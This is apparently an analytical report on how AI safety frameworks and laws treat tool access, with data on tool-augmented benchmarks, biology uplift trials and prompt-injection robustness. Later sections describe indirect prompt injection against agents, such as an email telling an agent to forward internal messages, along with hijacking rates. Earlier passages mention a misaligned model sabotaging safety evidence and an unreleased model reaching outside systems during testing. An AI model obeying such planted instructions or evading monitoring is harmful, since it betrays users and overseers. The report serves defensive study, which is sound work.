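
Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for one sooner. Anthropic measured those improvements by time elapsed because it had no way to measure how much they helped. Careful tests every six months may well be better than rushed ones every three, but the longer interval leaves more time for new tools to appear. In a full assessment, Anthropic had to consider the scaffolding a realistic attacker would have and test a version of the model without safety training but with at least basic training in using tools.

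Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed it as an ability to watch and said it would consider giving some users access before others. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has no threshold for hacking, which is why the policy didn't require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. This is a significant gap for decisions about access, because tools probably matter more in hacking than in the weapons research the policy covers.

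### A threshold that depends on use

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, writing that "large language models were essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the original policy. Models could now browse, run code, use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves, and Anthropic wrote that each new ability had brought new risks. The main table in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) accordingly lists "capability or usage" thresholds. Version 3.4 was the latest on the company's list in mid-November.

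Most of the table still concerns ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. But the threshold for misaligned systems covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. These conditions together must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

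Suppose one copy of a model helps people choose shoes, while an identical copy inside Anthropic writes training code for its successor and summarises the successor's safety tests. Only the internal copy would be likely to cross the threshold, which Anthropic expects to apply first inside AI companies. The threshold doesn't mainly depend on tools. Open internet access would make the shopping assistant more dangerous in some ways, but wouldn't give it any sensitive assets. The internal copy could distort important safety evidence without an internet connection.

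Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to remove any access. The company promises to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in regular Risk Reports. Its recommendations for the whole industry include restricting and compartmentalising what models can reach. Anthropic expects to meet these recommendations but does not commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy was firmer and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic reduced what crossing a threshold requires at the same time as it added access to the thresholds. It now argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

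Anthropic has since announced that it has crossed another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for automation to double the rate of progress. If a year's progress normally matched what a ninefold increase in effective compute would allow, the doubled rate would match an 81-fold increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. A company can therefore cross this threshold without connecting any model to anything new. The recommended safeguards do concern access, however. They are meant to stop even privileged employees from causing a catastrophe, and must account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces".

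### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework limited deployment or development based on a model's level of risk. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards, and could release it only if the score after safeguards was "Medium" or lower. Keeping a model offline could in principle have lowered that score.

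Version 2, from April 2025, separated the two questions more clearly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". A model keeps its rating regardless of its safeguards, and a group of senior safety staff then reviews whether those safeguards are sufficient. The group considers network limits in this review, which is how ChatGPT agent could keep its browser despite its "High" rating for biology.

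Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, centers on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The company aims to test models with scaffolding, so that the results reflect what others are likely to build with them. The framework's third version, published in September 2025, extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research.

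### Safeguards before release

A framework that applies at release is based on the assumption that the danger starts when customers get the model. This was reasonable for chatbots, since hardly anyone acted on what a half-trained model wrote. But agents learn by using tools, so during training they run code and may contact other computers many times. They do this before the developer has finished teaching them what not to do, and usually without the filters that protect the public product.

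OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, even those the company did not plan to release. This requirement became urgent in August 2026 because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing, and early evidence suggested that the upcoming Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, among its internal work, the company had been most closely watching the use of its best models and their training by trial and error. It considered these the "highest-risk workloads" because they can combine advanced abilities with "access to tools, sensitive systems, and internal or external networks". While a customer's agent might damage that customer's files, an agent inside OpenAI might reach the code and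 computers used to build the next model, so a mistake or a hidden aim could affect everyone who later uses that model.

Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in trial-and-error training or in tests. From 7 August it applied the rule to all use of Astra with tools. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a threshold based on tools, because a model that needs this monitoring when it has tools may not need it without them. But the rule governs internal monitoring, and OpenAI announced it separately from the framework that governs releases.

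The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so monitoring doesn't replace network isolation. OpenAI also tightened that isolation so that a single failure would not open a path to the internet. It stopped trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks while it made these changes, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

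OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) put it more strongly, reporting that the company was "rewriting the whole thing". If OpenAI does this, the framework's basic risk judgement could include a model's environment.

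Anthropic also considers its own use of its models more dangerous than customers' use, at least when the harm comes from a misaligned model. A heading in its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls catastrophic harm from misaligned models in customers' hands "unlikely compared with internal usage". The report treats sandboxing, during both training and everyday internal work, as a way to block harmful actions. Anthropic had recognized part of this problem in 2023, when its first policy covered models that might escape during internal use. For Level 3 models, Anthropic promised to check internal records for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions".

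### What the laws count

Company frameworks helped shape the first laws on advanced AI, and those laws also focus on capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. The criterion on tests of a model's capabilities also mentions its autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

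Tools are therefore one of several legal factors in Europe, along with the model's size, training data and number of users. Access to a tool does not by itself put a model in the stricter category, and the most advanced models probably qualify through their training anyway. The tool factor is also hard to apply to a model sold through an API, because such a model has no fixed set of tools. The Annex does not specify whether to count only the tools the developer supplies or everything customers might connect.

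The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats access to tools as an affordance and a possible source of systemic risk, alongside matters such as human oversight and the number of users. This is close to the approach of Sharkey and colleagues. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign have to test their models with scaffolding and tools that match the expected use, and reconsider their assessments when affordances change.

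California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has no threshold for tool access, but tools matter indirectly because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model could hardly do these things by itself without tools. Large developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic handles such legal definitions in separate compliance documents because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely.

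The US government expanded its pre-release testing of AI models in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the tests. Its statement, quoted in The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), describes "pre-deployment evaluations" meant to "better assess frontier AI capabilities", but does not mention what the released product will be able to access. Testers presumably give models tools, since it is hard to measure hacking ability without them. Such tests show what a model can do with a terminal, but they don't settle whether the version released to the public should have one.

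The tests need limits on access too, and OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to outside partners who run its riskier ones.

A federal law on these matters was still only a proposal in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one based on risk assessments, testing, limits on the speed of AI development and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in the rules. Tools are not one of the proposal's main principles, but evaluators with the same access as employees could at least see what internal agents are connected to.

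### A tool added three months later

Suppose a company assesses a model in March with web search and an offline code sandbox, and releases it with the same tools. In June the company adds a terminal with open internet access, without changing the model.

| Text | What the company would have to do in June |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 | Test again, because three months have passed |
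| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Nothing until six months of improvements have accumulated, unless the responsible officer orders an assessment |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Cover the change in the next Risk Report if it affects the analysis; publish a separate analysis sooner only if the model now counts as significantly more capable than any already analysed |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Reassess if the change is significant enough that the earlier reports no longer apply |
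| Google DeepMind's framework, third version | Reassess if the new version has meaningful new capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Reassess and update its report before releasing the terminal, if the tool materially changes the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a new transparency report if the model counts as substantially modified |
| US testing agreements | No published requirement to test again |

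Only version 1.0 triggered testing automatically, and it did so on a fixed schedule. If Anthropic had added the terminal in April, it could have waited until June to test. Version 1.0 also had the clearest consequence for a bad result. If new tests showed that earlier ones had underestimated the model and it belonged at a higher level, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe.

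Anthropic could reasonably reply that the June change should reveal nothing new about the model's abilities, because good tests in March would already have included a terminal, which an attacker could have attached. This is persuasive for questions such as whether the model can break into a network. It doesn't settle how often the model will obey a hidden instruction on a live website, or how much damage an ordinary mistake will do now that the model can reach other computers, because those depend on the product's actual connections. Frameworks written for catastrophes leave most such harms to a company's other policies.

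If the March report listed the offline sandbox as one of the reasons the risk was acceptable, version 3.4 would require Anthropic to keep its practice in line with that description or report the change, normally in a later Risk Report. That report may come months after customers start using the terminal, whereas the European code requires the new assessment before they do. Listing a limit as a safeguard therefore makes it harder to remove quietly, even when nothing requires the company to keep it.

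Most of the other requirements depend on words such as "significant", "material" or "substantially", and the developer is usually the first to judge whether a change meets them. It has an interest in deciding that a popular new feature is a small change. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they decide when a model is different enough to need new disclosures. Outsiders can then compare the company's decisions with its own rule.

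A customer might also add the terminal without the developer changing anything. The European code comes closest to covering this, because it also calls for developers to reconsider a model's risk when its use in other systems changes materially. The company frameworks rely mainly on initial tests with strong enough tools, which may be the only assessment that ever accounts for such a connection.

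## Experiments that compare models with and without tools

Testing a model on the same tasks with and without tools is the easiest way to see how much the tools add to its ability. AI companies now publish both scores for several general tests, though usually to show what a model can do rather than to justify a decision about access.

### Pairs of scores

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, designed to be hard even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic reports a score of 60.9 percent without tools and 65.0 percent when the model could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic also reports results with and without tools for other tests in the card.

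| Test | Task | Tools | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions in many subjects | Web search, web pages, code | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| GDP.pdf | Interpreting long professional documents | Code, image cropping | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Chartography | Reading specialised charts | Code, image cropping | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code for a machine part shown in pictures | Code, image cropping | 0.437 | 0.843 |

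The BenchCAD score is the volume shared by the model's part and the real part, divided by the total volume the two occupy, so a perfect copy scores 1.

Tools roughly doubled the scores on Chartography and BenchCAD, and neither test needs the internet. For Chartography, the model had a container with the image and standard software libraries, plus a cropping tool, so it could enlarge part of a chart and measure it with code. For BenchCAD, it could build the part, look at the result and correct it. Keeping a model offline while letting it run code would therefore not remove these gains. On GDP.pdf, where the model already had the whole document, tools made no real difference.

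The small gain on Humanity's Last Exam fits the prediction that access adds little on questions of knowledge, at least for a model this strong. To make the comparison fair, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source. Otherwise web access would have looked useful just because it let the model find the answers. The comparison combines search with code, so the separate contribution of each is unknown.

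### Tools measured as extra training

Four points on one test may be a bigger improvement than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, give it a tool and record its score. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool. The gain is

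C′ / C

If giving a model a browser improves its performance as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how many times more training compute a model would need to match the improvement from tools. One estimate was for Toolformer, a language model less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, which its developers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on certain tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the estimate was more than 20. For WebGPT's browser, the estimate was more than 13 on a question-answering test. Teaching the models to use these tools took little compute, about 0.1 percent as much as the original training for Toolformer and 0.01 percent for WebGPT.

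These figures apply to particular tasks. A calculator, for example, may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, without improving its writing. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The models of that time also needed a calculator for simple sums.

Comparing older models with tools to newer models without them gives a rough idea of how much tools currently help. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 64.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam for Claude Mythos Preview with tools, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 percent without tools in September. On this test, then, tools made a bigger difference than five months of Anthropic's progress. The difference was far larger on Chartography, where the older Claude Opus 5 scored 83.0 percent with tools, almost twice Fable 5.1's score without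 them. These comparisons are approximate because test conditions change between system cards. For example, Mythos 5's score without tools was 59.0 percent in one card and 57.8 percent in a later one.

Because tools are cheap to add, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by applying safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The buffer allows for improvements that others may make after release.

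### Early chemistry systems

Davidson and colleagues also warned that tools could make a model dangerous in a narrow field, for example by connecting it to robots that synthesise chemicals. They were referring to Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and run reactions on automated laboratory equipment. ChemCrow, another system from 2023, connected GPT-4 to a collection of chemistry programs. Chemists rated ChemCrow's answers above those of GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4 often failed to distinguish the two when it was used as the grader.

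The builders of these systems showed that a model with tools could check a chemical fact and then act on it, as did the tester who had GPT-4 find and order a compound during OpenAI's testing. But the builders were experts with good equipment, and they did not measure how much more a novice could do with the model than with a search engine.

### Trials with an internet control group

Anyone planning to misuse biology can already search the web. Researchers therefore compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have AI models.

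*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared novices with and without access to AI models in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no instructions. The tasks ranged from using a pipette to growing cells and producing a laboratory virus, and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous questions.

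Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Growing cells was easier, and 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also analyzed all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have done nothing or more than doubled the chance of success.

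In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task, which may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any other resource, including any single AI model.

On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, who could use the internet but not AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes this result less impressive.

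The study also relied on only ten people, none with a science background, for most of its written tests. They worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The other 47 participants could program, and each typically did one long task. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Both teams used models from around mid-2025, so better models do not explain why the results differ so much. The likelier reason is that text alone can solve a written problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory also needs manual skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong.

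More recent exercises involve stronger models but give weaker evidence about uplift. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic had teams of biologists and AI specialists plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done it without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November card on a later exercise, in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

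These are guesses about what would have happened without the model, and people are not good at such guesses. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

### What the trials imply about disconnection

An internet control group is useful for judging disconnection because a person with a browser can do much of the browsing that a disconnected model can't, such as finding a recent paper and pasting it in. To measure the effect of disconnection, a trial would need three groups: people with only the internet, people who also have a text-only model, and people whose model has its own tools. Neither trial separated the last two. In the computer-based study, participants could use Gemini Deep Research, which browses the web, up to once an hour, so the fourfold improvement includes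 some benefit from a connected model.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the multiple-choice questions directly to the models, apparently without tools, and the models often scored higher than the novices who were using them. This suggests that most of the help came from what the models already knew. If so, disconnecting the models would have removed little of it. A model's own tools probably help more with questions that require a long search of the literature, and SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on questions of this kind.

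A trial with all three groups would answer the question more directly, but it would be expensive. The laboratory trial had about 76 people in each group, and its results were still consistent with both no effect and a doubling. Detecting the smaller difference between two kinds of AI access would require many more participants.

### Changing the agent framework

The software around a model can affect its score as much as a new tool does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter from OpenAI. The adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, so the model did not have to start over after each move. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6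 Astra*, uses the higher figure.

The adapter improved the model's memory without giving it new contact with the outside world, so a rule that restricted only network access would not affect this kind of improvement. Mythos 5 also performed better as a group of agents than as a single agent, scoring 93.3 percent versus 88.0 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, according to R&D World.

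The format of a document can affect how well a model performs. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of old US Treasury bulletins as extracted text, and it answered 67.1 percent of the hardest questions correctly. The software company Databricks instead gave page images to Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model, and it scored 57.9 percent. The public version's safeguards may account for some of the gap. An awkward tool can also limit a model's performance, as when Operator misread Bitcoin wallet addresses in its screenshots.

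In hacking tests, evaluators more often vary how long a model can work than which tools it has. The AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, or short pieces of text, in its simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, and the models got further when allowed more tokens. All of them needed network access because the task was to break into other computers.

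Without that access, a model could only advise a person who typed the commands, so a fair comparison would have to account for that person's skill and time. An expert might lose a few hours, while a novice might never finish. The result would depend heavily on who took part, as in the biology trials.

### Small errors over a long task

Tests of single steps can make a tool look less important than it is. Suppose a task has n steps, each with a probability p of success, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing it is

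P = pⁿ

On a 20-step task, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time if each step is 95 percent reliable, and 82 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable.

A tool that lets the model check its work can produce this kind of improvement. If running its program after every step helps a coding agent find and fix four out of five errors, its error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. Its score on a test of single steps would improve by only four points, but its success rate on the whole task would rise by 46 points. Over 100 steps, its chance of success would rise from less than 1 percent to about 37 percent. The BenchCAD results fit this explanation. Anthropic found that extra computing helped particularly when the model had tools for looking at its intermediate results.

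The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that success on one step does not affect the chance of success on another. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a task will get many steps wrong. If a model is perfectly reliable on half of its tasks and 90 percent reliable per step on the rest, its average reliability per step is still 95 percent, but it completes 56 percent of 20-step tasks instead of the 36 percent given by the formula.

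A model's reliability can vary widely from task to task. Toolathlon is a set of 108 office and research tasks that require a model to choose among more than 600 tools. Fable 5.1 took about 24 turns on a typical attempt and succeeded in 77.8 percent of attempts. Anthropic reports that it completed 73.1 percent of the tasks three times out of three and 81.5 percent at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would have been 47 and 99 percent. The model could do most of the tasks reliably and failed some every time. Checking its work helps a model that makes occasional mistakes much more than one that lacks the skill a task requires.

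### How the gains change

Tools have helped stronger models much less than weaker ones on Humanity's Last Exam. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, a page that collects published scores, lists the figures for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
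| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools reduced Kimi K2.5's errors by about 30 percent but Fable 5.1's by only about 10 percent, so the stronger model's smaller improvement is not explained entirely by its having fewer errors to correct. The companies used different tools and software, so the exact percentages are not very meaningful, but the pattern is consistent with stronger models having already learned more of what weaker ones need to look up. If so, disconnecting models will become less useful for limiting access to knowledge as they improve.

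These scores help estimate whether an attempt would succeed, but not how many people would try or how much damage they would do. The AI Security Institute's simulated attack did not penalize models for setting off security alerts, so an attack that succeeded in the test could fail in practice. Safeguards also affect what the public can do with a model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work in a terminal, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and the more heavily restricted Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent.

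Tools can help a newer model more than its predecessor. On BenchCAD, they added 0.30 to the score of Fable 5 and 0.41 to that of Fable 5.1, released three months later. A company that wants to count a lack of tools as a safeguard therefore has to measure the difference again for each new model.

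## Tests of whether connected agents can be hijacked

Tools raise a model's scores partly by giving it more to read, and strangers wrote much of what it reads online. If the model can also act, a stranger may be able to control its actions through that text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, so it treats a sentence typed into a spreadsheet cell as data even if the sentence gives an order. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison's description of them as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

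Greshake and colleagues described the resulting attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and called it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read later instead of typing it into the chat. They tried it on a search assistant built on GPT-4. One planted instruction made the assistant spoil the user's search results. Another, placed in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, led it to a second instruction stored elsewhere. They also misdirected a model that could read pictures. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, and later tests measured how often it works.

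Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and every agent that summarises one of those inboxes will read it. Browser agents read even more content from strangers. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain an instruction.

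### The browser extension, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it published the results of 123 test attacks. When the extension acted without user approval, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, and new safeguards reduced this to 11.2 percent. Willison (2025) called that "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such a product would be a good idea. Anthropic didn't recommend running the extension without user approval.

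Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack in the pilot's original test succeeded against three newer models, even with the extra safeguards off. Anthropic retired the test and had professional attackers supply stronger attacks. Against these, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, failed 17.6 percent of the time. Adding the best filters of November 2025 lowered this only to 16.7 percent, so those filters did little to stop attacks written after them. The newer Opus 5 failed 3.8 percent of the time without safeguards and never with the current ones.

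The models have improved. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports that on an earlier set of 19 scenarios, a single attack succeeded about 18 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1 percent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. But a score of zero on an old test mainly shows that the test has become too easy.

### Rates in the tests of 2026

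Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives hijacking rates for Claude Fable 5.1 in several settings. The filters in the last column inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second check reviewed each action.

| Setting | Attacker's effort | Success without these filters | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Fixed attacks from public contests, one try | 0.1% | Not reported |
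| Coding, first automated attacker | 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of tries, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer by screen | 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
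| Browser | 10 tries at each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | None |

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in hijacking agents, produced the mixed tasks with the British and American government testers and several AI developers. It picked 1,804 contest entries that worked on several models and aimed at serious harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. When the attacker had 15 tries, Fable 5.1 failed 1.0 percent of the time. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2 percent of the time, and most others failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time.

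Gray Swan also built the two automated attackers used in the coding tests. Both attackers improve by trial and error, and they practised on the same 40 scenarios they were later scored on. Both coding rows use the same model and scenarios, but the success rate rose from 9 to 57 percent because the second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. A hijacking rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

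Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk being caught with every attempt. This is a fair point about an agent built inside one company, but it's less reassuring for a popular product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on it in private.

Another safeguard made the coding results worse. When Anthropic's hacking filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the harder coding test, about 64 percent of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack happened on a request it answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. Fable 5.1 may not be quite as strong as this suggests, because the filter chose which requests to divert. But users get both models together, so a filter meant to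 stop harmful users seems to have left honest users more exposed to attacks by outsiders.

OpenAI's results vary with how the attack arrives. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which means that about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. For that model, the security company NeuralTrust lists a robustness score of 1.000 for connectors but 0.910 for function calling, the method developers use to attach their own tools. If that gap is general, tools that outside developers attach are less well defended than connectors.

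Nobody can properly rank the companies from figures like these. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 didn't separate results by type of access or give results for repeated attempts, while Google reported Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving the underlying rates.

Outside tests of whole products are less encouraging. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that in a review of 100 agents already in use, only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document, and coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's percentages, which mostly count attempts rather than agents. Agents in use may also run on older models with no filters. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider.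 PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its tasks resemble real work more than a short test does.

### How small rates add up

In the previous section's arithmetic, small errors accumulated over a long task. They accumulate for an attacker too, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

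P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 percent per attempt, the attacker has a 10 percent chance after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 87 percent after 200.

Readers can check the formula against Anthropic's results because they include both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
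| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Fable 5.1, computer control | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |
| Opus 5, coding, filters on | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Opus 5, coding, filters off | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |

The formula works well in the first two rows, though these include only five and two successful attacks. Its predictions for the coding tests are far too high because the successes were concentrated in scenarios that failed repeatedly, while others withstood all 200 attempts. Repetition helps an attacker who has found a weak spot much more than one who hasn't. Even so, attacks succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios, with a success rate of only 0.39 percent per attempt.

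The same caution applies when an attacker emails a thousand agents. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hijacked, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of hijacking at least one, assuming the agents' responses are independent. Many of the agents run on the same model with the same instructions, so an email that fails on one will probably fail on most of them, and one that works may work on hundreds. The average number of victims is still one, but successful attacks are rarer and hijack more agents at once, which makes them harder to notice in a small test. Attackers have a reason to look for an email that works on many agents, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents.

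### Restricting combinations of access

If no model resists every attack, a developer can limit the agent's access so that a successful hijacking achieves little. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may control, and a way to send information out. Lockdown Mode later broke up this combination. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

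The software vendor PolicyLayer treats the trifecta as a problem of combined capabilities that engineers can solve without waiting for better models. Users can easily create the combination by accident, because they add connections one at a time and each looks harmless. A single service may also supply all three capabilities. For example, an account on a code-sharing site can hold private projects, show the agent comments from strangers and let it publish changes that anyone can read.

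Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

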